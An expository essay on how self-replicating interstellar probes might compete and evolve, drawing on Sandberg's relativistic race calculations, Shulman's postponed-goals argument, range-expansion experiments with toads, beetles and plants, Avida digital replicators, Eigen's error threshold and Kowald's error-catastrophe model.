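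Matter is much denser inside a galaxy than between galaxies, and they concede that launching probes from the Sun to the whole universe may not be feasible. They suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the Galaxy, which would add a generation or two. Probes bound for stars in the same galaxy could fly more slowly, and at lower speeds fewer grains are large enough to destroy them. Even so, crossing 50,000 light years of the Galaxy's disc would be harder than the emptiness between galaxies suggests.

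### The price of speed

Sandberg returned to the subject in *Space races* (2018), where he considered what happens if the builders are in a hurry. He assumes a civilisation that has a mass R of resources and can turn matter into energy without loss. The civilisation makes a fraction f of the mass into probes and turns the rest into energy to launch them.

The energy available is (1 − f)Rc². A probe of mass m needs (γ − 1)mc² to reach its speed, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) is the factor by which a moving object's total energy exceeds its energy at rest. All the probes together have mass fR, so they need (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two amounts equal gives

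γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

For the first part of the range, speed is cheap. A civilisation that burns 13% of its mass can send the other 87% off at half the speed of light. After that, each gain requires more energy and saves less time, as these figures from the formula show:

| Speed | Share of mass burned | Launch energy per probe, in units of mc² | Time to cross 50,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
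| 0.5c | 13% | 0.15 | 100,000 years |
| 0.8c | 40% | 0.67 | 62,500 years |
| 0.9c | 56% | 1.3 | 55,556 years |
| 0.99c | 86% | 6.1 | 50,505 years |
| 0.999c | 96% | 21.4 | 50,050 years |

A probe travelling at 0.999c needs 3.5 times as much energy as one at 0.99c and arrives 455 years sooner. Adding more energy could save at most another 50 years, because light takes 50,000 years to cover the same distance.

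Braking can be much harder than launching. A rocket must carry enough fuel to slow both its payload and the fuel it has not yet burned, so its mass grows very steeply with speed. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion rocket that brings a 30-gram payload to rest must weigh 20 kilograms to stop from 0.5c, nearly 14 tonnes from 0.8c and over a billion tonnes from 0.99c. Better engines greatly reduce this mass. With a perfect rocket that turns all its fuel into light, a probe needs to weigh only 3.7 times its payload to stop from 0.87c.

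Dust and gas limit a probe's speed, however much launch energy is available. According to *Space races*, a probe can survive at most the collision energy that would break all its chemical bonds, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. For a collision with a dust grain of 2.5 millionths of a gram, this sets a speed limit of 0.13c for a 30-gram probe and 0.63c for a one-kilogram probe. Heavier probes can fly faster, but they need more energy. Gas also heats the probe, because each atom strikes it like a particle from an accelerator. A one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, or about 0.997c, though a long thin probe could go faster.

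### Who wins a race and what it uses up

Sandberg then considers two groups that start from the same place at the same time. Whichever group reaches a star first keeps it, because occupants who can turn matter into energy could destroy the star's resources before an invader benefited from them. If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everywhere by sending probes of the same mass to the same targets and using its extra resources to make them faster.

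The poorer group can still compete by concentrating on a few good targets and sending faster probes there, which works if the richer group does not find out in time. It can also collect resources nearby before attempting the long flight. In Sandberg's example, the richer group has 80% of a solar system's resources and reaches a star 200 light years away in 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 0.55c, so it would take 361 years. If it first spends time settling its neighbourhood and then puts everything it gathers into a fast launch, it can arrive after 214 years. Fewer than seven years of gathering would not be enough, and more than 40 would give the richer group too long a lead.

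The first group could have done the same, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake. The example shows that competition can bring back some of the stops that direct launches avoid, but it adds only one or two generations to the journey, far fewer than 500.

Stops can also extend a probe's range on journeys between galaxies, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at half the speed of light can get 86% farther if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. The benefit is smaller for very fast probes, and even a journey of ten billion years would involve only about ten stops.

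Sandberg concludes that a race consumes very little compared with what it can reach. The radius within which a civilisation must gather resources grows only as the cube root of γ − 1. Even for γ = 100 million, far beyond what any probe made of ordinary matter could survive, the radius is 464 times the one needed for γ = 2. Sending a one-tonne probe to each of ten billion stars at γ = 3.7, or 0.96c, would take 37 billion tonnes for the probes and launch energy together, about the mass of an asteroid three kilometres across.

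Expansion could use far more resources in two situations. If flights are so dangerous that most probes fail, builders may need enormous numbers of them. And if both sides have reached the highest speed a probe can survive, they may send more and more probes in the hope that one of theirs arrives first. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets. He also warns that expansion can do harm even if travel uses few resources. Groups that have lost contact with each other can no longer enforce rules, and he argues that conflicts or incentives to use resources early could waste most of the value those resources would have in the distant future.

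### Does the speed limit weaken the race?

Near the speed of light, even a small increase in speed takes a lot of energy, so differences in launch energy have less effect on arrival time. If a group halves the launch energy of each probe, probes that would have flown at 0.5c take about 34,000 years longer to cross 50,000 light years. The delay is about 1,100 years for probes that would have flown at 0.99c, and only about 130 years at 0.999c. A lineage whose probes fly close to the speed of light can therefore divert much of their launch energy to other uses and arrive only slightly later.

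How much a slight delay matters depends on how regular the journeys are. If every probe arrived on schedule and the first to arrive kept the star, a lineage that was 130 years late would lose every contested star. The race would then be more intense near the speed limit, since each side would have to use a lot of resources to gain a lead of a few years. But breakdowns, detours and differences in building time could easily make arrival times vary by more than 130 years. If the variation were several times larger than the delay, the lineage that used fewer resources would still win nearly half of the contested stars.

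The speed limit thus weakens selection for speed when chance delays are large compared with the gap between competitors. It weakens selection less among probes travelling well below the limit. At the twentieth of the speed of light that Barrow and Tipler had in mind, relativity hardly affects the energy needed, and halving the energy reduces the speed by about 29%. Selection therefore has the most generations and the largest differences in speed to act on when probes expand slowly in short hops.

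### Postponing other goals

In Hanson's model, the lineage that spends half of its output on research or monuments falls behind because it does so during the expansion. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation with other goals could avoid this penalty by waiting. He imagined two civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time from neighbouring stars. One wants to fill the universe with good lives, and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. The first can copy the second's behaviour until it has claimed the last star within reach, then use its stars to support good lives.

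During the expansion, the only extra load on the first civilisation's probes is a set of instructions for later. These might add a billionth to the large store of data a probe already needs for navigation and manufacture, and that store is a small part of the probe's mass. Shulman suggested that the extra load might slow the probes by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. Variations in the distances between stars would affect their progress far more.

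The argument also depends on probes having a limited distance to travel. If the distance were unlimited, a faster civilisation would eventually surround one with even the slightest handicap. But because the universe is expanding, probes can never reach galaxies beyond about 15 billion light years, so the faster civilisation has only a limited distance in which to pull ahead.

The slower civilisation should still have much of what it claims left to use. Burning resources for speed helps most early on, when many stars lie ahead. At the last stars within reach, there is no reason to burn anything because there is nowhere left to go. Stars reached late make up a large part of the total, since half the volume of a sphere lies beyond 79% of its radius.

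### How small handicaps add up

Selection at the leading edge acts on small differences in every generation, so their effects compound. If one lineage leaves 1% fewer successors than its rival in each generation, the ratio of its numbers to the rival's falls to 98% of its starting value after two generations, to 0.7% after 500, and to effectively zero after 10,000. The handicap matters once its size multiplied by the number of generations approaches 1.

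By this test, one part in a trillion is harmless, because even if it reduced the number of successors by the same proportion each generation, the loss over 10,000 generations would be one part in 100 million. A civilisation that uses 1% of its output for its goals while it is still expanding could be in serious trouble if it spreads by short jumps, but direct launches could avoid nearly all of that trouble.

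The calculation overstates the danger by assuming that the faster lineage always has room for its additional descendants. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, points out that nothing can multiply exponentially in space for long, since each new colony takes up room and its probes have to travel farther to find more. In a flat disc, the number of occupied stars can grow only as the square of the time. After the first 100 jumps of equal length, the next one adds just 2% to the total. A slower lineage therefore loses stars it might have reached later, but it keeps those it already holds unless another lineage takes them.

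Vallstrom also doubts that evolution must favour the fastest reproduction, noting that animal species generally do not reproduce as fast as they could. This is better evidence about the crowded interior of the settled region than about its edge, because biological theory predicts faster reproduction where resources are plentiful and neighbours are few.

Because the handicap is so small, the outcome depends on whether the postponed goal survives until the probes need it. Selection cannot preserve instructions that have no effect during the expansion. A probe that has lost them flies just as fast and leaves just as many copies, and the loss may go unnoticed until the probe fails to stop. If each generation had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing them, 63% of lineages would do so over 10,000 generations, 5% over 500 and 0.02% over two. Shulman expected redundant copies and error-correcting codes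 to make the real chance far lower. If they do, the civilisation can use many short jumps instead of the long ones its plan would otherwise need.

The probes also have to recognise when to stop expanding. Those that switch to their final purpose too early give up stars to their rivals, while those that keep postponing the switch behave exactly like the pure expanders. The plan also requires a lineage to hold its stars after it stops. A rival that kept expanding could put all its resources into weapons, while the lineage that stopped would have to divert part of its own to defence.

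### Competing in numbers

More recent discussion, including an exchange on Wei Dai's forum page, has focused on whether an uncoordinated race would use up most of what the competitors want. Hanson's paper does not estimate the fraction lost. Its model would be consistent with colonists consuming most of the starlight emitted during the race, which is a tiny part of the energy the stars contain.

Those who expect little waste rely on the same physics as Sandberg. Extra energy soon stops adding useful speed, and probes may reach every star in a galaxy in one or two jumps. Opponents argue that competitors who can no longer send faster probes can still send more of them, or escort them with warships.

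A simple game shows how expensive this could become. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend amounts a and b, the first player receives the share a/(a + b) of the second galaxy and keeps whatever it did not spend, for a total of

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

When both players spend 0.25, neither can do better by changing only their own spending. They then divide the second galaxy equally, just as they would have if both had spent almost nothing. Together they have used up half of the first galaxy, so each ends up with 0.75 instead of nearly 1.

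The result depends on the assumption that a larger budget always wins a larger share. This could be true if the side with more ships wins space battles, or if each probe has a small independent chance of arriving first. The assumption fails if a modest number of probes is enough to claim a star and a few defenders can hold it. If spending above 0.01 no longer affects the outcome, for example, both players stop at 0.01 and together keep 98% of the first galaxy.

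How quickly a colony can use a star's energy also matters. A colony that relies on starlight may gather little energy before the front has moved far away, but one that can convert the star's mass directly into energy, perhaps with small black holes, could launch its own probes while there are still targets in range. Direct launches across the whole universe would leave few such targets. But if probes can travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies everywhere behind the first launches would still have targets to compete for, and the number of generations would rise again.

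## Experiments on spreading organisms and self-copying programs

Nobody can watch probes evolve, but biologists have measured how plants and animals change as they spread into empty territory. These measurements test whether an expanding front favours faster spread, as Hanson's model predicts. Researchers have also bred computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors, and these experiments show what happens to speed when copying becomes unreliable.

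### Spatial sorting

When a population expands, its fastest members reach the edge first. Shine, Brown and Phillips (2011), in *An evolutionary process that assembles phenotypes through space rather than through time*, called this spatial sorting. If animals born in one place all head the same way, those that have travelled farthest by breeding time will be at the front and will breed with one another. Some got there through speed, others through endurance or by keeping a straight course, and their offspring can inherit several of these advantages at once. After some generations, the front can contain animals that travel farther than any of the founders, even without new mutations. Shine and his co-authors compare this to a rowing race in which boats that are close together swap crew members at intervals. The leading boats swap good rowers, so some end up with even better crews.

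Sorting can occur even when fast animals leave no more offspring than slow ones. The same paper describes a computer model in which an animal's tendency to disperse did not affect its number of young. Genes for dispersal did not become more common in a population that stayed in place for 500 generations, but they were common at the front after 100 generations of expansion. In nature, ordinary selection usually acts as well, because animals at the edge have fewer competitors.

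Distance would separate fast lineages of probes from slow ones, as it does in spreading organisms. But probes that copy themselves do not mate, so their descendants would not combine the strengths of two lineages.

### Cane toads in Australia

Cane toads are native to South America. In 1935, people brought them from Hawai'i to northeastern Australia to control insect pests, and the toads have been spreading ever since. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads. Across tropical Australia, the distance a toad covered in a day rose from about 20 metres to 200 metres as the invasion moved west. The northwestern front sped up from less than 15 kilometres a year to more than 50.

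Toads in French Guiana, part of their native range, move little, so the toads at the front probably became more mobile, rather than those in long-settled areas becoming less so. Offspring raised in captivity inherit some of their parents' tendency to disperse, so the difference is not just a response to local conditions.

The changes did not improve the toads in every way. In *Locomotor performance in an invasive species*, Llewelyn, Phillips and colleagues (2010) found that toads from the front had more endurance than toads from an area colonised long before, but were no faster. The traits that help toads disperse also cause spinal injuries, and highly dispersive toads die at a higher rate. *Living on the Edge*, a review of invasion fronts by Haubrock, Abreo and colleagues (2026), reports that toads at the front also have lower fecundity. Selection at the front can therefore favour animals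 that are individually worse off, as long as they reach the front.

The toads did not speed up in this way in Hawai'i or along Australia's east coast, where the southern front advances less than 10 kilometres a year. Hawai'i had little vacant habitat, and its dry ground makes long trips risky. Cold nights probably slow the toads in the south. So a spreading population speeds up only if the territory ahead is free and individuals benefit from travelling far.

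According to Shine and colleagues, the toads probably first stopped returning to the same shelter every morning, and later began to travel farther each night. All cane toads can travel fast when conditions suit them, but those in the northwest do it whenever they can. The first changes in a lineage of probes might be just as simple. Shortening the stay at each star could require changing only one number in the control software, whereas flying faster might require a new engine.

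It is hard to tell from the toad record how much of the acceleration came from evolution, because the invasion happened once and the toads were entering hotter and drier country while they evolved. Such problems are common in field evidence.

### Controlled experiments

Three teams dealt with this problem by letting some populations evolve while they spread and preventing others from doing so.

In *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016) worked with thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that almost always pollinates itself, so its offspring are practically clones. They sowed equal shares of 14 genotypes at one end of a row of pots and let the seeds disperse. In the control rows, they replaced each new generation with the same number of plants picked at random from the original seed stock,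 so the populations could grow and spread but the mix of genotypes did not change. Some rows had gaps between the pots that were 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travels.

In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) started each population with 50 bean beetles in a row of dishes, each containing seven black-eyed peas. Once a generation, the beetles had two hours to crawl through tubes to other dishes. In nine populations, they bred wherever they ended up. In nine others, the experimenters mixed all the beetles together and redistributed them at random, without changing how many males and females each dish held, so fast beetles were no more likely than slow ones to breed at the front. In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer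 and Melbourne (2017) used nearly the same method on flour beetles, with 28 undisturbed populations and 29 shuffled ones.

| Experiment | Organism | Generations | Gain in spread from evolution | Effect on variation between populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Thale cress | 6 | 11% without gaps, 200% with the widest gaps | Smaller |
| Ochocki and Miller | Bean beetle | 10 | 8.9% | Variance in speed 41 times larger |
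| Weiss-Lehman and colleagues | Flour beetle | 8 | 6% | Variance in distance almost doubled |

Evolution increased the average spread in all three experiments, but the gains in unbroken habitat were modest. The 11% gain for plants narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 95% confidence interval for the flour beetles' gain ran from 1.3% to 11.6%.

The effect was far larger in plants that had to cross gaps. Populations that could not evolve slowed as the gaps widened from 4 to 12 seed distances, while evolving populations did not. Taller plants, whose seeds tended to travel farther, did better in rows with wider gaps. Williams and colleagues think good competitors also had an advantage, because a pot has to fill up before it produces enough seeds for one to cross the gap.

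Of these experiments, the one on plants with gaps between habitats most closely resembles an interstellar expansion. The lineages copy themselves and live on separate islands of habitat, and each island must build up its numbers before it can settle the next one. A colony in Hanson's model likewise has to gather enough resources to launch many probes. But the experiment only changed the proportions of 14 genotypes already present at the start. As the team points out, it does not show how fast a population would evolve through new mutations.

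The bean beetles evolved to travel farther and spread faster, but their reproductive rate did not change. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015) also saw dispersal increase in small laboratory landscapes, while the organisms at the margin evolved to use their food more prudently. They suggest that dispersing well conflicts with foraging aggressively. This complicates Hanson's prediction that colonists at the edge will use up whatever lets them grow quickly. Probes might not face the same conflict, depending on their engineering.

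### Why evolution made beetles less predictable

The beetle populations that could evolve differed more from one another than the shuffled ones, and the two slowest bean beetle populations were both evolving. In the plants, evolution made the outcome more uniform. Williams, Hufbauer and Miller (2019), in *How Evolution Modifies the Variability of Range Expansion*, attribute this difference partly to sexual reproduction. When beetles mate, their offspring have new combinations of genes. Some are faster than their parents and some slower, and chance affects which of them reach the edge. A fast plant clone keeps its combination of genes, so the same clone can win in every row. Spider mites can reproduce with or without sex, and evolution had little effect on how much their populations varied.

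They also expected evolution to make spread less predictable where few individuals live at the front. But the flour beetles had the largest populations at the front of the species compared, and evolution still made their spread more variable. The explanation based on sex fits the results better, though it rests on only a few species.

If it is right, probes should behave more like the plants. Suppose the builders launched several models that differed in speed. The fastest sustainable model would usually end up at the front, and repeating the expansion would give the same result. New mutations would be less predictable, because chance strongly influences which ones survive at an edge with few founders.

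### Harmful variants at the edge

*The Rate of Beneficial Mutations Surfing on the Wave* explains how an expansion can spread genes that give no advantage. A few pioneers at the front multiply because they have access to empty space, and some of their offspring stay close to the front and multiply in turn. The paper describes the pioneers' genes as surfing on the expansion. Even harmful genes can become common this way, and biologists call the resulting loss of fitness expansion load.

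Ochocki and Miller suspect that gene surfing caused much of the extra variation in their experiment, in which one or two beetles often founded the outermost dishes. In the flour beetles, growth rates at the edge fell 9.9% below those of the shuffled populations. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found hardly any correlation between dispersal and breeding, which is evidence against the explanation that good dispersers had less energy left to breed. They think surfing is a likely cause, although they did not examine the genes. The evolving populations still spread faster on average because the gain in dispersal outweighed the loss in growth.

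Expansion load also occurs outside these experiments. *Allele surfing causes maladaptation in a Pacific salmon of conservation concern* reports more signs of harmful mutations in populations farther from the southern site where the species probably survived before it spread. Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues (2020) studied the same process in bacteria, which reproduce without sex and acquire new mutations as they spread, in *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*. According to *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, ten times as many mutations reach high frequency in an expanding colony as in uniform growth. Haubrock and colleagues conclude that a front may advance rapidly, stall or die out locally, depending on whether helpful or harmful processes are stronger.

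In Hanson's model, a single surviving probe founds each new colony at the edge, so everything the colony builds inherits that probe's mutations. The flight removes some harmful mutations, such as one that weakens the shield, but a flaw in the factory does no harm until the probe has landed.

Suppose such a flaw reduces a colony's average number of successors from 1 to 0.99. If probes fail independently, a rough calculation gives a normal colony a 1.9% chance of still having descendants after 100 generations and a flawed colony a 1.1% chance. Most lineages of either kind die out through bad luck, so some flawed ones will outlast normal ones. After 1,000 generations, however, the chances are 0.2% for the normal colony and less than one in a million for the flawed one.

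Small flaws could therefore surf for hundreds of generations, but selection would eventually remove them if sound lineages were advancing alongside. An interstellar front would be wide enough to have many lineages side by side, whereas in a single row of dishes a harmful gene may have no competitors once it reaches the end. Williams, Hufbauer and Miller list the effect of extra dimensions among the open questions.

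### Programs that copy themselves

Avida is a computer system in which short programs compete for memory and processor time. To reproduce, a program has to set aside memory, copy its instructions there and split off the copy. Programs that do this quickly are more likely to leave copies. The experimenter sets the rate of copying errors, which can be zero.

In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues used Avida to evolve pairs of populations from 40 ancestors, with a mutation rate four times as high in one population of each pair. In 12 pairs, the leading program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When these programs competed, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the mutation rate was high enough, because more of its mutated copies still worked.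 "Flattest" refers to a plot of fitness against genetic change, where a robust program sits on a broad, low hill and a fragile one on a steep peak.

An invented example shows why the winner changes. Let a program make w copies in a given time, with an average of U mutations per copy, and let f be the share of mutations that ruin a copy. If mutations strike independently, it produces

w × e^(−fU)

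working copies. Suppose a fast program has w = 1.5 and f = 0.8, and a slow but robust one has w = 1 and f = 0.4. At U = 0.1, the fast program leads by 1.38 to 0.96. At U = 2, it loses by 0.30 to 0.45. The two are level at about one mutation per copy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same effect for traits that vary continuously. A lower fitness peak can beat a higher one if it is broad enough compared with the size of typical mutations.

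This would hardly slow a race between well-made probes. If there is only one mutation per 10,000 copies, the robust program's advantage would offset a loss of only 0.004% in copying rate. More accurate copying would protect the blueprint, but it would also remove a reason for selection to favour robustness over speed.

In other Avida experiments, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015, *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*) tested whether every self-replicator can evolve. They generated three billion random programs of 8, 15 or 30 instructions and found 170 that could reproduce. They let these evolve for 1,000 generations in populations of 3,600, with selection for faster copying. Most of the programs more than doubled their fitness. The team called the other 3% or so evolutionarily sterile, which is a little too strong, since a program that improved by 90% would also count.

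Many of the longer programs could not copy themselves exactly, even with random errors turned off, because their own instructions introduced changes. A badly designed copier in a probe could similarly alter the copies without any damage from outside.

In principle, a self-replicating program could be completely sterile, meaning that every possible mutation would stop it from reproducing. A probe built this way could not evolve by mutation, which engineers might find attractive. But LaBar's team notes that more adaptable replicators could outcompete such a fragile one. A fleet of sterile probes would therefore still be vulnerable to probes from elsewhere.

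The results do not settle how common sterility would be among designed machines. The team also tested the standard Avida ancestor, which people wrote by hand. It evolved new functions in only one of ten trials, the poorest result among the programs of its length. This fits Ellery's view that engineered machines are brittle, but the evidence comes from a single program. In a follow-up, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) divided replicators into two classes by how they work. One class was better at evolving faster replication, which they linked to the structure of its copying machinery. Designers might therefore be able to choose a copying method that makes evolution less likely.

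### Where probes would get their variation

The animals and plants in the controlled experiments varied genetically from the start. Ochocki and Miller combined ten beetle lines from around the world and let them interbreed for ten generations before the test. Evolution could act within a few generations because genes for faster spread were already present. A fleet of identical probes would have no such variation and would have to wait for mutations. *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses* notes that the toads' spread across Australia accelerated despite their low genetic diversity, which suggests that modest variation can be enough. However, the toads could still recombine that variation by mating.

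Mutation rates may differ even more. In the Avida test of copying speed, one copy in ten received a changed instruction, which gives about 360 mutants per generation in a population of 3,600. If one probe in 10,000 carries a new mutation, a front of 10,000 systems gets about one mutant founder per generation. That front would need 360,000 generations to try as many mutants as the Avida population tried in 1,000. A front of ten million systems would need only 360. A large front can therefore make up for a low mutation rate, though a much larger share of probe mutations might be useless.

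Probes could also regain some of the benefits of sex by exchanging software. If one lineage developed a better way to mine asteroids and another a better shield, a single probe could acquire both designs by radio. Haubrock and colleagues report that newcomers from the long-settled core can restore genetic diversity at an invasion front, and updates from home could do something similar for probes. Faulty designs could spread the same way, so probes would need a way to check the updates they accept.

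## How errors build up from one generation to the next

A lineage deteriorates if harmful errors enter it faster than selection removes them. Copying mistakes can damage the blueprint. The machinery can also deteriorate while the blueprint stays perfect, because badly made tools make the next set of tools.

### How long a blueprint can be

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much information selection can preserve. He was interested in the first self-copying molecules, but the calculation applies to anything that reproduces by copying a string of symbols.

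Suppose a blueprint has L symbols and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, independently of the others. A copy is then free of errors with probability (1 − u)^L. Suppose also that a probe with the correct blueprint leaves a successors for every one that a damaged probe leaves. Only its error-free successors keep the correct version going, so that version persists if

a(1 − u)^L > 1.

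Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

L < ln(a) / −ln(1 − u) ≈ ln(a)/u.

If correct probes leave twice as many successors as damaged ones, and the copier makes one error per billion symbols, selection can preserve a blueprint of about 690 million symbols. That error rate is close to the lowest in living cells. *Conditioning as a route to stereotyped behavior in growing populations* (2026) gives the error rate of the enzymes that copy DNA as one in 100 million to one in a billion.

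If the symbols are bits, 690 million of them take up about 87 megabytes, which is very little for a machine that has to run a factory and make its own decisions. A blueprint of a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, would need a copier that makes fewer than seven errors per ten trillion bits. Error-correcting codes are the obvious way to achieve that rate.

The correct version becomes rarer well before the threshold. With the same advantage and error rate, and many generations for the population to settle, the formula gives these shares:

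| Length of blueprint | Copies without a new error | Probes with the correct blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million symbols | 90% | 81% |
| 350 million | 70% | 41% |
| 600 million | 55% | 10% |
| 700 million | just under 50% | none |

Eigen's co-author Peter Schuster, in *Evolution on “realistic” fitness landscapes*, notes that the 1971 estimate leaves out mutations that restore the correct sequence. These are so rare for a long blueprint that the omission hardly matters. The estimate also assumes that all damaged versions do equally badly, which is a more serious simplification. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) stresses that the formula holds only in that case, and describes another case, with a large class of equally fit sequences, where there is no threshold.

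Symbols that can change without doing harm also raise the limit modestly. Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, calculated that if a share λ of all single changes is harmless, the longest sustainable sequence grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ). They tested this on simulated RNA molecules of 76 symbols, in which the right shape gave a tenfold advantage and about 40% of changes were harmless. The formula predicted that selection would fail to preserve the shape at an error rate of 5% per symbol, and in the simulation it failed between 4.5% and 4.8%. For the probe with 690 million symbols, 40% harmless changes would raise the limit to about 1.2 billion, although the number of symbols that matter would still be 690 million.

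### What a lineage loses first

In a real blueprint, damage to some parts would reduce reproduction much more than damage to others. If the parts work independently, each has its own threshold. For example, a set of instructions might be 20 million symbols long, with a copier that makes one error per billion symbols. Selection can preserve these instructions if they double the number of successors, but not if they add only 1%, because the limit for a 1% advantage is about 10 million symbols.

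A deteriorating lineage would therefore tend to lose long instructions that contribute little to reproduction, such as those for a telescope or for sending reports home. The builders may have launched the probes for these functions. For instructions with no effect on reproduction, such as Shulman's postponed goals, a is 1 and the formula gives a limit of zero.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily end the expansion. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish losing the best version from extinction. If damaged probes can still reproduce, they replace the best version and the fleet continues in a worse state. The fleet dies out only if every version leaves, on average, fewer than one accurate copy of itself.

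Ellery expects nearly all mutations to be fatal, in which case no damaged version could take over. The limit would then depend on how many copies each probe makes. For a probe that makes two copies, it is again about 690 million symbols, but beyond that limit the fleet would shrink and die out. Probes this easily disabled would be safer for everyone else, though less reliable for their builders.

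Even below the threshold, a small population can lose its last correct blueprint by chance. The best remaining version then has one error, and the population may later lose that version too. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, because each loss is almost impossible to reverse. It would particularly threaten an isolated group of colonies descended from a few probes.

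For early life, the threshold creates a paradox. Accurate copying requires complex machinery, but a molecule long enough to encode that machinery could not survive inaccurate copying. Probe builders avoid this problem because they can make an accurate copier before the first launch. They also have a reason to keep the error rate far below the threshold. Altenberg (2019), in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?*, quotes Eigen and Schuster's remark that evolution is fastest at the threshold, so a fleet that copied just accurately enough to survive would also be the most likely to evolve.

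### Machines that build machines

A worn lathe can do more lasting damage than a warped heat shield, which endangers only the probe that carries it. The lathe may make slightly inaccurate parts for the next factory, including parts for that factory's own lathe. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that flaws of this kind could stop an expansion even if the data in the probes' computers never changed.

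Kowald, who worked at Newcastle University's Institute for Ageing, took the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, including those that form part of new ribosomes. They sometimes make mistakes, and in 1963 Leslie Orgel pointed out that a faulty ribosome might build even faultier ones, until the cell could no longer make working proteins. This error catastrophe occurs in the cell's machinery, so it could happen even if the DNA were sound.

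To show what the same process would do to probes, Kowald made a toy model. The quality of a probe after n generations is

S(n) = q^n,

where 1 is perfect and q is the share of quality that each generation keeps. Poorer probes take longer to copy themselves, and below a critical quality S_d they cannot do it at all. The building time is

T(n) = k/(S(n) − S_d),

where k sets the overall pace. Kowald chose q = 0.95, so each generation loses 5% of its quality, and S_d = 0.1. Setting k = 425 makes the first building period 500 years. The stars are 5 light years apart and the probes fly at 0.01c, so each flight also takes 500 years. The expansion then goes as follows:

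| Generation | Distance | Quality | Building time | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 light years | 95% | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| 10 | 50 light years | 60% | 850 years | 11,600 years |
| 20 | 100 light years | 36% | 1,640 years | 29,000 years |
| 30 | 150 light years | 21% | 3,700 years | 59,900 years |
| 40 | 200 light years | 13% | 14,900 years | 143,500 years |
| 44 | 220 light years | 10.5% | 90,900 years | 324,000 years |

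Copying stops in the 45th generation, when quality falls below the critical level. Kowald gives 225 light years as the limit that the expansion approaches but never reaches. The last 20 light years take longer than the first 200. Without the decline in quality, probes would have covered 225 light years in 45,000 years.

Kowald offered this as an answer to the Fermi paradox. The Galaxy might contain many civilisations, each with a small sphere of probes around it, and we would see none of them unless we lived inside one of those spheres. The paper's title refers to NASA's Dawn spacecraft, which found no sign of a probe when it visited Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt and a likely place for a probe to mine.

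The limit of 225 light years depends almost entirely on the 5% loss, which Kowald chose for illustration. The number of generations before failure is ln(S_d)/ln(q), or roughly 2.3 divided by the loss per generation. A loss of 1% allows 229 generations and a reach of about 1,100 light years. With a loss of 0.01%, probes could make 23,000 jumps of 5 light years before failing, enough to cross the Galaxy. With jumps of 100 light years, even probes that lose 5% each time would get 4,400 light years from home.

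### Decline is not inevitable

Kowald's formula makes quality fall in every generation for any q below 1, but the biology behind it also allows errors to level off. Kowald cites models of protein synthesis by Hoffmann (1974) and by Kirkwood and Holliday (1975), in which errors grow without limit only if the ribosomes are less accurate than a critical value. Living cells normally operate above that value, where the error rate settles at a stable level.

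A simple calculation shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose that even a perfect factory builds machines with 1% of their parts flawed, and that a factory's own flaws add r times as many flaws to what it builds. If f is the flawed share in one generation, the share in the next is

0.01 + r × f.

In both cases below, a perfect factory has a 1% error rate, and r is how strongly a factory's own flaws affect its products. With r = 0.5, the flaws never exceed 2%, however many generations pass. With r = 1.1, they reach 16% after 10 generations and 98% after 25.

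Engineers can reduce that effect. A slightly bent tool can still make a straight part if the factory measures the part and corrects it. If the factory measures against something that does not wear out, such as a wavelength of light, errors in one generation's tools need not pass to the next. The measuring equipment also has to be built and can have flaws, but it only has to be good enough to keep r below 1.

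Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe with a stable error level. The argument is that they would not want to.

### Whether builders would choose low accuracy

According to Kowald, probes would grow out of ordinary space industry. Machines that repaired and built other machines on nearby moons and asteroids would gradually become able to make almost everything they needed, and from there, copying the whole system would be a small step. The builders would want to explore neighbouring stars and perhaps watch them for military threats. Distant stars would interest them much less, because even without any decline, a probe would take 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light years away, and Kowald guesses that intelligent beings live a few thousand years at most, even if they abolish ageing.

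Impatient builders would want the first copies quickly. Very inaccurate factories would be slow because their equipment would work badly, and very accurate ones would be slow because they would reject more parts and need more inspection machines. Building would be fastest at an intermediate accuracy, which Kowald places below the accuracy needed for indefinite copying. Kowald concludes that rational builders would choose a value between these two, so their probes would always fail in the end.

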